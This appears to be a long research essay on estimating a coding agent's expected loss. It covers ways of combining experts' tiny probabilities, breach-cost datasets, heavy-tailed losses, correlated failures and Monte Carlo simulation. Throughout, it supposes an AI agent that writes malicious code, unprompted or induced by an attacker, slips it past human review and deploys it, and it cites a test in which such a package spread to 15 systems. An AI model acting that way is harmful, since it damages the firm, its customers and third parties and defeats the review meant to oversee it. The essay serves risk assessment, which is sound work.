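Suppose the engineers' final answers are 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 0.0022. The geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is 0.0001. The coding agent's expected loss is $533,000 a year with the arithmetic mean and $24,000 with the geometric mean.

The highest answer contributes 90% of the arithmetic mean. If the engineer who gave it had failed Cooke's test and received no weight, the mean of the other four would be 0.00028, an eighth of the mean of all five. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low answers. Lowering the smallest answer from one in a million to one in a trillion hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean to 0.000006. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. On four questions about extinction in the 2022 tournament, 3% to 6% of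 the answers were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the engineers is right and the firm has no idea which. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being the true rate, so the probability for the next deployment is the average of the five answers. The arithmetic means for separate causes also add up to the arithmetic mean of the engineers' totals. Suppose one engineer estimates 0.01 for malicious code that the agent writes unprompted and 0.0001 for code that an attacker induces, while another estimates the reverse. Both give a total of 0.0101. The arithmetic means for the two causes also add up to 0.0101, but the geometric means are 0.001 each and add up to 0.002.

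The geometric mean makes more sense if the engineers are all estimating the same rate and err by random factors. An estimate that is ten times too high then cancels out one that is ten times too low, whereas the high estimate dominates an arithmetic mean. Unlike an arithmetic mean with fixed weights, the geometric mean (strictly, of odds instead of probabilities) also gives the same result whether the engineers update on new evidence before or after the firm combines their answers, as long as they agree on what the evidence implies.

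For a new kind of agent, the engineers probably disagree more because of different beliefs about how it works than because of random error. That favors the arithmetic mean for calculating an expected loss. It also means a fairly small test can settle much of the disagreement. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01 would almost never complete 1,000 runs without failing. If the firm starts with equal weights on the five answers and updates them after 1,000 clean runs, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.0022 to 0.00014, close to the geometric mean. This assumes the runs resemble real work and that somebody would notice a failure.

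### How people judge tiny probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris write that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. An elicitation asks people to think about such an event, so it may itself raise their estimate.

Experts' estimates also depend on how they think about the uncertainty. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to zero or one for events that seem knowable in principle than for events that seem random. An engineer who thinks of the agent as either flawed or sound may therefore give a probability closer to zero than a colleague with the same evidence who thinks of each deployment's outcome as random.

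The response scale can have an enormous effect on people's estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

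Asking for percentages may have pulled the first answers up toward whole numbers, and the examples, which went as low as 1 in 10 million, may have pulled the later answers down. The follow-up changed both, so it can't separate their effects. In the online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff guessed that the format mattered less to the tournament's own participants. But even a factor much smaller than 750,000 could outweigh everything else in the estimate for the coding agent. The firm could check for this effect by asking each engineer the question both ways, a few weeks apart.

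Asking for frequencies is a common remedy, and it works best when people can picture the group. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking Dutch medical specialists for probabilities concerning cancer of the esophagus. The specialists found that a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1 gave them too little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. But they also found it very hard to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. For the coding agent, 100 deployments would be far too few, since a rate of 0.0001 implies a hundredth of an event. The firm could ask how many events to expect in a million deployments, or how many years would pass between events on average.

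A firm could also ask experts whether a malicious deployment is more or less likely than an event with a known rate, such as an employee's account being hacked. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris planned to test such comparisons, using lightning as an example. People may find comparing easier than producing a number, but the known rates can anchor their answers, just as the examples in the "1 in X" survey can. The firm should therefore include some events with rates well above its own guess and some well below.

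### Specialists, forecasters and language models

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already think a danger is large are also more likely to study it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI catastrophe as a priority, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

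Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best performers together all improved accuracy. That record is little evidence of how well superforecasters can predict events with a probability of one in 10,000, because forecasts of such events are very hard to score.

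Superforecasters have sometimes given low probabilities to AI advances that then happened. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that they had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better, but a firm assessing an AI agent would be unwise to rely on general forecasters alone.

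Language models are much cheaper to consult than human experts. SaferAI compared a model's estimates with those of its human experts on one scenario. The estimates agreed reasonably well on probabilities, but the model gave more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. SaferAI wants more validation before relying heavily on models.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a procedure for obtaining a model's probability. The prompt describes the evidence and the event but leaves out decisions and payoffs, because they might influence the answer. The researchers ask five times in separate contexts and average the results. The choice of average matters for rare events here too. For example, four answers of 0.0001 and one of 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of about 0.002. Averaging reduces the randomness in the model's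 answers but not the errors they share, so the five answers are closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five. If the coding agent runs on the same model, the estimate may leave out dangers that the agent also misses.

### A survey on computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much AI could increase the damage from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They work at GovAI, an AI governance research nonprofit, and ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded in the summer of 2025. All 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded to a second wave that winter.

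Respondents read a 16-page briefing and estimated the risk in 2026 in two scenarios. In the first, AI would not improve further. In the second, AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write "elite exploits" within three months. Elite exploits are attack programs that take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Halstead and Righetti assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

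| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | Hackers can write elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one worm causing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The ratios between the columns are all between 3 and 4.5, although the experts' probabilities are more than twice the superforecasters'. The survey therefore supports a severalfold increase in risk from this ability more strongly than it supports any of the absolute figures. The historical record is too sparse to show which group's baseline probability is more accurate. One worm since 2009, NotPetya, caused about $10 billion of damage, and one event in 17 years is compatible with an annual rate anywhere from 0.15% to 33%.

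Halstead and Righetti find the $10 billion and $15 billion estimates implausible because the historical average is around $1 billion a year. The estimates may be so high partly because of how people handle small probabilities. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1% to the range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. A respondent who wrote 0.1% to mean "almost impossible", but would have accepted 0.001% just as readily, could have added billions of dollars to the total without intending to.

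The two groups also disagreed about which attackers would cause the damage, so similar totals can come from quite different theories. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other, and Halstead and Righetti suggest a Delphi process for a future version. They left their own estimates out of the briefing to avoid anchoring respondents, but now think they should have included them so that respondents could explain where they disagreed.

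They also argue that combining many people's estimates tends to cancel both random and systematic errors. Combining estimates can cancel biases that differ from person to person, but not a bias that the whole panel shares. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in early 2026, Halstead and Righetti could no longer rule out that a freely available model of that level, without safeguards, would qualify. Both groups' forecasts had probably been too late.

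### 272 experts on 24 risks

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts and 24 types of AI risk. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was between 2025 and 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The researchers then averaged the points. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

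According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Some risks would stay above 10% even if organizations took practical steps to reduce them.

These numbers are hard to use as probabilities. An expert with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give each level 20%, close to the highest results. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a one-in-10,000 chance would have to give it a hundredth of a point. Because the researchers used an arithmetic mean, a result of 21.5% could come from most experts answering about 20%, or from a fifth of them being nearly certain and the rest giving it almost nothing.

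The levels of harm also leave a gap between severe financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. Readers can't combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several of them. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%.

The study is better evidence of which dangers a large group of specialists worries about most, since they rated every risk on the same scale. The ranking is still uncertain where risks differ by only half a percentage point. It gives the firm with the coding agent a reason to look closely at cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how often the firm's own agent will deploy malicious code. To estimate that, the firm would do better to ask its engineers about the trigger rate and measure the other steps. The trigger rate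 is around one in 200, which is far easier to judge than one in 10,000.

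## Estimating the damage

The damage estimate matters as much as the probability, since a tenfold error in either changes the expected loss tenfold. Damage is hard to estimate even though thousands of companies have suffered breaches and many have added up the cost. The insurance claims in NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) range from less than $1,000 to more than $500 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which breaches the assessor treats as comparable and whose losses they include.

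### Adding up the parts

Suppose the firm with the coding agent sells software to other businesses and holds personal records on 20,000 people. The malicious code lets an attacker copy the records and, in one breach out of ten, shut down the service. The firm could build up its $1,000,000 from parts like these, all hypothetical:

| Part | Basis | Average cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Investigators, repairs, notifying people | $250,000 | Firm and insurer |
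| Downtime | Ten days at $200,000 a day, in one breach out of ten | $200,000 | Firm and insurer |
| Data loss | Restoring damaged files | $50,000 | Firm and insurer |
| Lost customers | 50 customers, each worth $5,000 in future profit | $250,000 | Firm's owners |
| Legal liability | $100,000 for lawyers, $150,000 in compensation | $250,000 | Firm and insurer |
| Harm to third parties | 20,000 people lose $50 each in money and time | $1,000,000 | Those people, minus the compensation |

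The firm's own loss is $1,000,000. The loss to everyone is $1,850,000, which excludes the $150,000 in compensation because that money moves from the firm to the people it harmed. At the assumed rate of 0.024 breaches a year, the firm's expected loss is $24,000 a year, which is the figure it needs to work out what it can afford. The expected loss to everyone is $44,400 a year, which is the figure a regulator needs.

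Harm to outsiders can go well beyond customers. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* describes an incident that halted a carmaker's production, hurt the wider British economy and led to class-action lawsuits. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) mathematically models firms that give more capable AI systems more access than their controls can safely contain. In some of these cases, the firm should give a better system a smaller role, and counting losses to outsiders makes such cases more common.

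Insurance covers only part of the firm's share. In NetDiligence's data, insurers paid 69% of the cost of incidents at companies with less than $2 billion in annual revenue, and 27% at larger ones.

Each row in the table has to be an average over all breaches, including those in which that cost is zero. In the example, nine breaches out of ten cost the firm $800,000, and the tenth, which causes a shutdown, costs $2.8 million. An assessor who pictured an ordinary breach would leave out the shutdown and estimate $800,000. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers about 70,000 US insurance claims, found that business interruption losses occurred in only about 10% of the claims it could break down but made up around 22% of the cost.

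Published breakdowns can show whether part of an estimate looks too large or too small. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* divides the average cost of a breach, $4.44 million, into $1.47 million for detecting and investigating it, $1.38 million for lost business, $1.20 million for the response afterward and $0.39 million for notification. Lost business, which includes downtime and departing customers, is 31% of IBM's total but 45% of the firm's own loss in the example. That could be right for a company that sells an online service, but the firm should be able to explain the difference.

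### Access, time and reversibility

The damage an agent can do depends largely on what it can access. FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* estimates that an agent with access to 500,000 personal records could cause a $75 million loss, at $150 a record, while one that can read only part of a customer database could cause a loss of about $200,000.

Limiting access reduces the possible loss, but multiplying by a cost per record is unreliable at this scale. IBM warns against using its per-record figures for breaches of millions of records, because the largest breach in its 2025 sample had 113,620 records. The FAIR Institute's example is more than four times that size. Some costs, such as the cost of an investigation, also don't double when the number of records doubles.

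For the coding agent, the relevant access includes everything its code can reach when it runs, such as customer databases, payment systems and other companies' networks. In Choi's model, damage is proportional both to how widely a firm deploys AI and to how much authority each system has, so doubling both would quadruple the damage. This relationship is assumed for simplicity rather than measured, but it explains why an old damage estimate can become too low as an agent gradually gains users and permissions.

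Failures do more damage the longer they go unnoticed. The malicious package from Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems in about an hour, and it could have reached many more in a month. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Damage Distributions* page multiplies the estimated damage by 1 if someone catches the problem within a day, by 1.5 within a week, by 3 within a month and by 5 if it takes longer.

IBM's data show a smaller effect over longer periods. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. This 1.3-fold difference may still overstate the benefit of a faster response, because complicated breaches take longer and cost more.

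The framework recommends IBM's report for calibrating breach costs. The average breach in that report took 247 days, so its costs already include a long delay. A user who multiplied IBM's average cost by 5 for slow detection would count the delay twice.

How much speed helps depends on what the firm can undo. It can remove bad code in minutes and restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't take back leaked medical records. A simple formula separates the two kinds of loss:

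damage = irreversible loss + cost per hour × hours until recovery

Suppose a breach causes $300,000 of irreversible loss and then costs $5,000 an hour for 140 hours, for a total of $1,000,000. Recovering in 14 hours would cut the total to $370,000. Even instant recovery would leave the $300,000 loss, which the firm could reduce only by restricting what the agent can reach.

### Median or mean

In the table, Gooen doesn't say whether $1,000,000 is the median cost of a breach or the mean. If damage follows a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1.5, the mean is about three times the median. The table also includes the framework's own distribution for a data breach, which has a median of $200,000 and a σ of 1.2.

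| Distribution | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Coding agent's expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 is the median | $1,000,000 | $3.1 million | $11.8 million | $33 million | $74,000 |
| $1,000,000 is the mean | $325,000 | $1,000,000 | $3.8 million | $10.6 million | $24,000 |
| Framework's data breach | $200,000 | $410,000 | $1.4 million | $3.3 million | $9,900 |

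The worked example's $1,000,000 breach is around the 91st percentile of the framework's breach distribution, so it is much worse than the framework's typical breach. The framework's figures for buggy code also differ between pages. The *Damage Distributions* page assumes a 2% probability and an average damage of about $12,000, which gives an expected damage of $240 per deployment, while the worked example gives $1,000.

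The spread matters as much as the median. With a median of $1,000,000 and a σ of 2 instead of 1.5, the mean would be $7.4 million. Few people could say from intuition which σ is right, so it is easier to ask for a median and a 95th percentile. Dividing the 95th percentile by the median, taking the natural logarithm, and dividing the result by 1.645 gives σ.

The same calculation can expose mistakes in a published range. For a medium infrastructure incident, the framework specifies a median of $2,000 and a σ of 0.7, and gives a 90% range of $500 to $10,000. But these parameters give a range of about $630 to $6,300. They imply that about 1% of incidents would cost more than $10,000, whereas the stated range implies 5%. Keeping the median and raising σ to 0.98 would put the 95th percentile at $10,000 and raise the mean from about $2,600 to $3,200.

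The framework also multiplies the sum of several types of damage by 1.3 because those types tend to occur together. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the parts are correlated. If legal costs average $250,000 per breach and downtime averages $200,000, the total averages $450,000 even if both always occur in the same breaches. Correlation widens the spread of the total, so that very bad cases are worse and mild ones are milder. Raising every case by 30% overstates the average and doesn't reproduce that wider spread.

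### What the records show

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives the best-known figure, an average of $4.99 million per breach. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) instead uses losses from public records such as company filings and lawsuits. Insurers' figures are mostly lower. Coalition's average claim, for example, was $116,000 in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

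| Source | Incidents | Median | Mean | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 breached organizations, 2025–2026 | – | $4.99 million | – |
| Cyentia Institute | Publicly recorded losses, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | $1 million or more | 10% above $920,000, 2.5% above $5 million |
| NetDiligence, revenue under $2 billion | 8,936 insurance claims, 2020–2024 | – | $264,000 | 4% at $1 million or more |
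| NetDiligence, larger companies | 235 insurance claims, 2020–2024 | – | $10.3 million | 43% at $1 million or more |

Verizon withholds its exact mean, partly to keep language models from spreading it on social media. Its median and IBM's mean differ by a factor of 60, but much of that gap comes from comparing a median with a mean. The rest comes from how each source finds its cases and which costs it includes.

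IBM's researchers interview people at organizations that have had a breach and agreed to take part. The 2025 report acknowledges that this isn't a statistical sample, that organizations that declined may have had different costs, and that the sample probably favors companies with mature security programs. The study also excludes very small and very large breaches. Its average cost is therefore probably too high for a small company's ordinary incident, and it has no data on catastrophic ones.

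Public records overrepresent incidents that someone had to disclose or that journalists noticed. Most of the incidents in Cyentia Institute's data have no recorded loss, and the recorded losses mostly cover direct costs. To see what the data might be missing, the institute looked at 2024 incidents that a news-monitoring service found. Their median loss was $28.5 million, 30 times the 2024 median of $950,000 in the institute's usual data. The news reports covered the same kinds of industries, but the press mostly writes about large losses.

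Insurance claims include many small incidents that never become public. But they come only from insured companies and leave out costs that the policy doesn't cover. Verizon also excludes claims that paid nothing, which removes many small losses. When a loss reached the policy limit, Verizon can record only the limit. Recent claims may still grow as lawsuits proceed, so Verizon describes its figures as a floor.

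Academic studies provide less independent confirmation than you would expect from their number. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) lists several that use loss data from Advisen. The Cyentia Institute also relies heavily on this dataset, now owned by Zywave. If the dataset omits a type of loss, all of these studies may miss it. Other researchers have used SAS OpRisk, a database of companies' operational losses.

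Company size narrows the range somewhat. For firms with less than $100 million in revenue, Cyentia Institute gives a median of $357,000 and a 95th percentile of $9.1 million. A lognormal with those values has a mean of about $2.5 million. NetDiligence's mean for smaller companies is $264,000, though its category includes firms with up to $2 billion in revenue. If the firm with the coding agent is fairly small, $1,000,000 is a defensible mean. Using the two sources' means instead gives an expected loss between about $6,000 and $60,000 a year. For a large company, $1,000,000 is probably too low.

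None of these averages is specific to malicious code that a company's own AI agent deployed. The closest match may be attacks by malicious insiders, which cost an average of $4.92 million in IBM's 2025 data, 11% more than breaches in general. For intrusions into computer systems, Cyentia Institute's latest trend figures are a median of $1.3 million and a 90th percentile of $7.4 million. That suggests $1 million is closer to a median than a mean for this type of breach, at least among incidents that become public.

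For harms with no record, Carpenter and colleagues recommend estimating the cost of detailed scenarios, as terrorism insurers do. They point out that regulators assessing a new drug usually know how serious liver damage is and mainly need to know how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, the severity may be as uncertain as the probability. The firm could describe a mild, a serious and a disastrous breach, estimate the cost of each using the parts above, and average the costs, weighting each by how likely that kind of breach is once a breach has occurred.

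### Averages that never settle

In NetDiligence's data, the average claim for smaller companies rose from $244,000 in 2021 to $436,000 in 2022, then fell to $205,000. Two claims of more than $100 million explain much of the increase. Among larger companies, the yearly average ranged from $3.0 million to $20.5 million. The eight largest of the 9,171 claims costing at least $1,000 made up at least a quarter of the total cost. Anyone who sampled a few hundred claims would probably miss all eight and underestimate the mean.

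A Pareto distribution describes losses like these. Above some minimum loss,

probability that a loss exceeds *x* = (minimum / *x*)^α

where α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times rarer. If α is 0.65, they are only about 4.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds more than twice as much to the average as the step before. The sum never stops growing, and the theoretical mean is infinite. This happens whenever α is 1 or less. A sample still has an average, but with an α of 0.65, collecting ten times as many losses would typically make that average about 3.5 times higher.

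Several studies have estimated an α below 1 for cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 from two studies by the economist Martin Eling and co-authors. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most were "of the infinite mean type", whatever the industry or kind of incident. This could make cyber risk uninsurable, since an insurer can't base a premium on an infinite expected loss.

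*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), however, argues that properly testing whether cyber catastrophes follow such a distribution would require many more cases than anyone has. Many analysts still use a lognormal, whose mean is always finite. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes one for estimating companies' losses but acknowledges that it understates the most extreme losses.

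The published percentiles support that concession. A lognormal fitted to Cyentia Institute's median and 95th percentile has a σ of 2.4 and a mean of about $11 million, but the actual mean was $14 million. The gap is proportionally wider in Verizon's data. A lognormal fitted to the published median and either upper percentile has a mean below $750,000, while the actual mean is at least $1 million.

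But a tail can be heavier than a lognormal's and still have a finite mean. Between the top 10% and top 2.5% of Verizon's claims, losses become four times rarer as they become 5.4 times larger, which corresponds to an α of 0.82. A lognormal with a σ of 2.4 would look almost the same over that range, with an apparent α of 0.85. The two distributions diverge only among larger losses, where there are few cases to tell them apart. If Cyentia Institute's losses follow the lognormal, one in 1,000 exceeds about $1 billion, but that threshold rises to about $13 billion if losses above the 95th percentile follow a Pareto with an α of 0.65.

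For a single firm the mean is always finite, because the firm can't lose more than it has. But the mean then depends mostly on that limit. Suppose breaches cost at least $100,000 and follow a Pareto with an α of 0.65 up to the largest possible loss:

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss per breach | Coding agent's expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.2 million | $30,000 |
| $100 million | $3.0 million | $72,000 |
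| $1 billion | $7.0 million | $168,000 |

The median is $290,000 in every row, and 95% of breaches cost less than $10 million, so years of data on ordinary incidents would hardly help the firm choose between the rows. It would learn more by working out the worst thing the agent's code could do with its current access. Customers, creditors and the public bear any losses above the firm's limit.

### One update, many victims

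On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, so when it failed to process the update, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that.

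CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had crashed could no longer start normally, and technicians spent days repairing them one by one. Nobody had acted maliciously. Gooen's figure of $20,000 for buggy code may be reasonable for an internal tool, but it would be far too low as an average for software used this widely.

Suppose the coding agent's firm supplies software to 500 companies, and a malicious deployment costs each of them $200,000. One such event causes $100 million of damage, and if it happens every 42 years on average, the expected loss is about $2.4 million a year. If each company instead had its own agent with the same failure rate, and the agents failed independently, the expected loss would be the same, but it would come from about 12 breaches a year costing $200,000 each. An insurer could plan for those breaches fairly easily, whereas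 a single $100 million loss might bankrupt the supplier.

Insurance data show the same pattern. In Verizon's claims data, claims involving malware or crippling bugs in widely used software had a median of $252,666, three times the overall median. The top 2.5% exceeded $100 million, and even these amounts were policy limits, not full losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* likewise argues that the real tail risk comes from events that hit many companies at once, and notes that insurers have been able to absorb even the largest losses at single companies, such as those from the Marriott and Capital One breaches.

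Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents affecting several organizations at $90 million. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of the 50 largest, and Cyentia Institute attributes 99% of the recorded losses to those 34. The most costly incidents usually spread through trusted access or shared data. A coding agent that can update other companies' software has this kind of trusted access, so its damage estimate should start with the number of companies that install its code.

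### Harms without a price

Some harms have no market price. If malicious code disabled a hospital's systems and a patient died, the hospital's bills and legal costs would not measure the loss. To compare safety measures, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

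Leaving deaths out of the estimate because they are hard to price would in effect value them at zero. The Delegation Risk Framework uses a median of $10 million and a mean of $11.3 million for the cost of a death. If one breach in 100 led to a death, the average damage per breach would rise by about $113,000, which is 11% of the coding agent's $1,000,000.

The framework rates its confidence in this value as "High", but the value is a convention for policy decisions, not a prediction of what a court would award or a family would accept. People's willingness to pay also depends on their income, and it is estimated from small risks that they often chose to take, such as a dangerous job. The value may not apply to a large risk that a company imposes on strangers. Multiplying the value by millions of deaths would also leave out the collapse of institutions that people depend on.

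Losses of privacy and public trust are even harder to price. The framework labels its figures for reputational damage low-confidence, and they cover only the company's losses. For harms like these, an assessor can report the number of deaths or exposed medical records alongside the dollar total, so that readers who value those harms differently can recalculate it.

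## Combining probability and damage under uncertainty

Multiplying 0.0001 by $1,000,000 gives $100 per deployment, but that treats both numbers as known. Suppose the firm thinks the probability is about 0.0001 and is 90% sure that it lies between 0.00001 and 0.001. It uses a lognormal distribution for the probability, and the lognormal from the previous section for the damage, with a median of $1,000,000 and a σ of 1.5. It assumes for now that the probability and the damage are independent.

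The range for the probability runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, so its σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the medians multiply and the variances (the squares of the σs) add:

median = 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100

σ² = 1.40² + 1.5² = 4.21

mean = $100 × e^(4.21/2) = $821

The expected loss is therefore about eight times the estimate calculated from the medians. Over a year of 240 deployments, it is $197,000 instead of $24,000. The estimate rises because the firm has accounted for its uncertainty, not because the agent has become more dangerous. Each true value could be several times higher or lower than its median, and the higher possibilities raise the average more than the lower ones reduce it.

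The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* shows the same gap on a smaller scale. For each of its three harm modes, it displays the mean probability times the median damage. These figures add up to $155 a month, while the simulated mean is $222. Almost half of the difference comes from the rarest harm mode, a security vulnerability, because its damage has the widest spread.

### Two ranges with the same mean

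The range around the $821 depends on whether the damage is uncertain because costs vary by chance from one breach to the next, or because all breaches cost about the same amount and the firm doesn't know what that amount is.

| Why the damage is uncertain | Median expected loss | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | $308 | $31 to $3,080 | $821 |
| Ignorance of a fixed cost | $100 | $3.40 to $2,920 | $821 |

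In the first case, the expected cost is the agent's rate times the average damage, $3.08 million, so the firm is unsure only about the rate. In the second case, the firm is unsure about both numbers, so the range is wider. The means are the same because both are averages over all the possible rates and damages, and the reason for the uncertainty doesn't change that average. Real breaches combine the two cases, since costs vary and the firm is also unsure of their average.

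About 99.97% of deployments and about 95% of years cost the firm nothing, but when a breach does happen, it almost always costs far more than the top of either range. Neither range, then, describes what the firm will pay. The percentiles in the Delegation Risk Framework's calculator have the same limitation. Its 95th percentile is $557, but if the three harms are independent, a one-in-20 month would cost about $1,100.

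### Monte Carlo simulation

A formula is enough for two lognormals. With a dozen harm modes and distributions of different shapes, assessors usually turn to Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the algebra with random draws:

1. Draw a probability from its distribution.
2. Draw a damage from its distribution.
3. Multiply the two, and add the results for any other harm modes.
4. Repeat at least 10,000 times.
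5. Average the results to get the expected loss, and sort them to read off the percentiles.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this procedure for SaferAI's cyberattack models. They fit a distribution to each expert's range for each factor and sample from those distributions. The ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about each factor, so the spread of the results also mostly reflects that uncertainty, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

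To see that variation, the firm has to simulate the breaches themselves, but a simulation can miss rare events. At a rate of 0.0001 per deployment, a simulation of 10,000 deployments contains one breach on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the assessor would estimate the expected loss as zero.

To estimate the expected loss, the firm can multiply the damage in each draw by the probability of a breach, as in step 3, instead of simulating whether a breach occurs. Every draw then contributes to the estimate. With 10,000 draws from the firm's distributions, the standard error is about $67, or 8% of the mean. Simulating whether each deployment has a breach would require about 5.4 million deployments for the same precision. For annual losses, the firm can calculate the chance of a year without a breach and simulate only the other years. At a known breach rate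 of 0.0001, it would simulate 10,000 years with at least one breach and give them a total weight of 2.4%, the chance of at least one breach in a year.

A simulation with two loops separates chance from lack of knowledge, which PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists among the method's typical strengths. The outer loop draws a rate, and the inner loop simulates many years at that rate. For the coding agent, the firm would be 90% sure that the chance of a breach in a year is between 0.24% and 21%. A single loop would average over the rates to give one figure, 5.5%. That is the right figure for a bet on next year, but it doesn't show how much new evidence could change it.

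### Where better evidence helps

The variances of the logarithms add, so each input's contribution to the spread is its share of the total variance. The probability contributes 1.96 of the 4.21, or 47%, and the damage contributes 2.25, or 53%. If every breach costs the same unknown amount, research into either input is about equally useful. If the damage varies only by chance, the firm can narrow its range only by learning more about the probability.

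Halving the probability's σ would narrow its 90% range to 0.00003–0.0003. If the median stayed at 0.0001, the mean expected loss would fall from $821 to $394. But the firm's research could also raise the median. If the original distribution was reasonable, the possible increases and decreases in the mean balance out on average, so the firm shouldn't count on research to lower the estimate.

The same method works for the steps of the event tree. With the intervals from the hypothetical tests described earlier, the trigger rate accounts for a little under half of the variance on a logarithmic scale, the review's miss rate for about 42%, and the agent's rate of writing malicious code for only about a tenth. Testing the agent in more re-created triggering situations would therefore do little to reduce the uncertainty, although it may be the easiest test to run.

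Together these intervals give an overall probability between about 0.00004 and 0.0003, a much narrower range than the firm's. The firm's range is wider because it has to allow for what the intervals leave out, such as tests that don't resemble real work and branches missing from the tree.

### When probability and damage rise together

An agent with broad permissions has more ways to deploy malicious code, and the code can do more harm once it is live. Code subtle enough to get past the reviewers may also stay hidden longer. In cases like these, high probabilities and high damages tend to occur together, so multiplying their separate means underestimates the expected damage.

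If the logarithms of the two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the product becomes

σ² = 1.40² + 1.5² + 2 × ρ × 1.40 × 1.5

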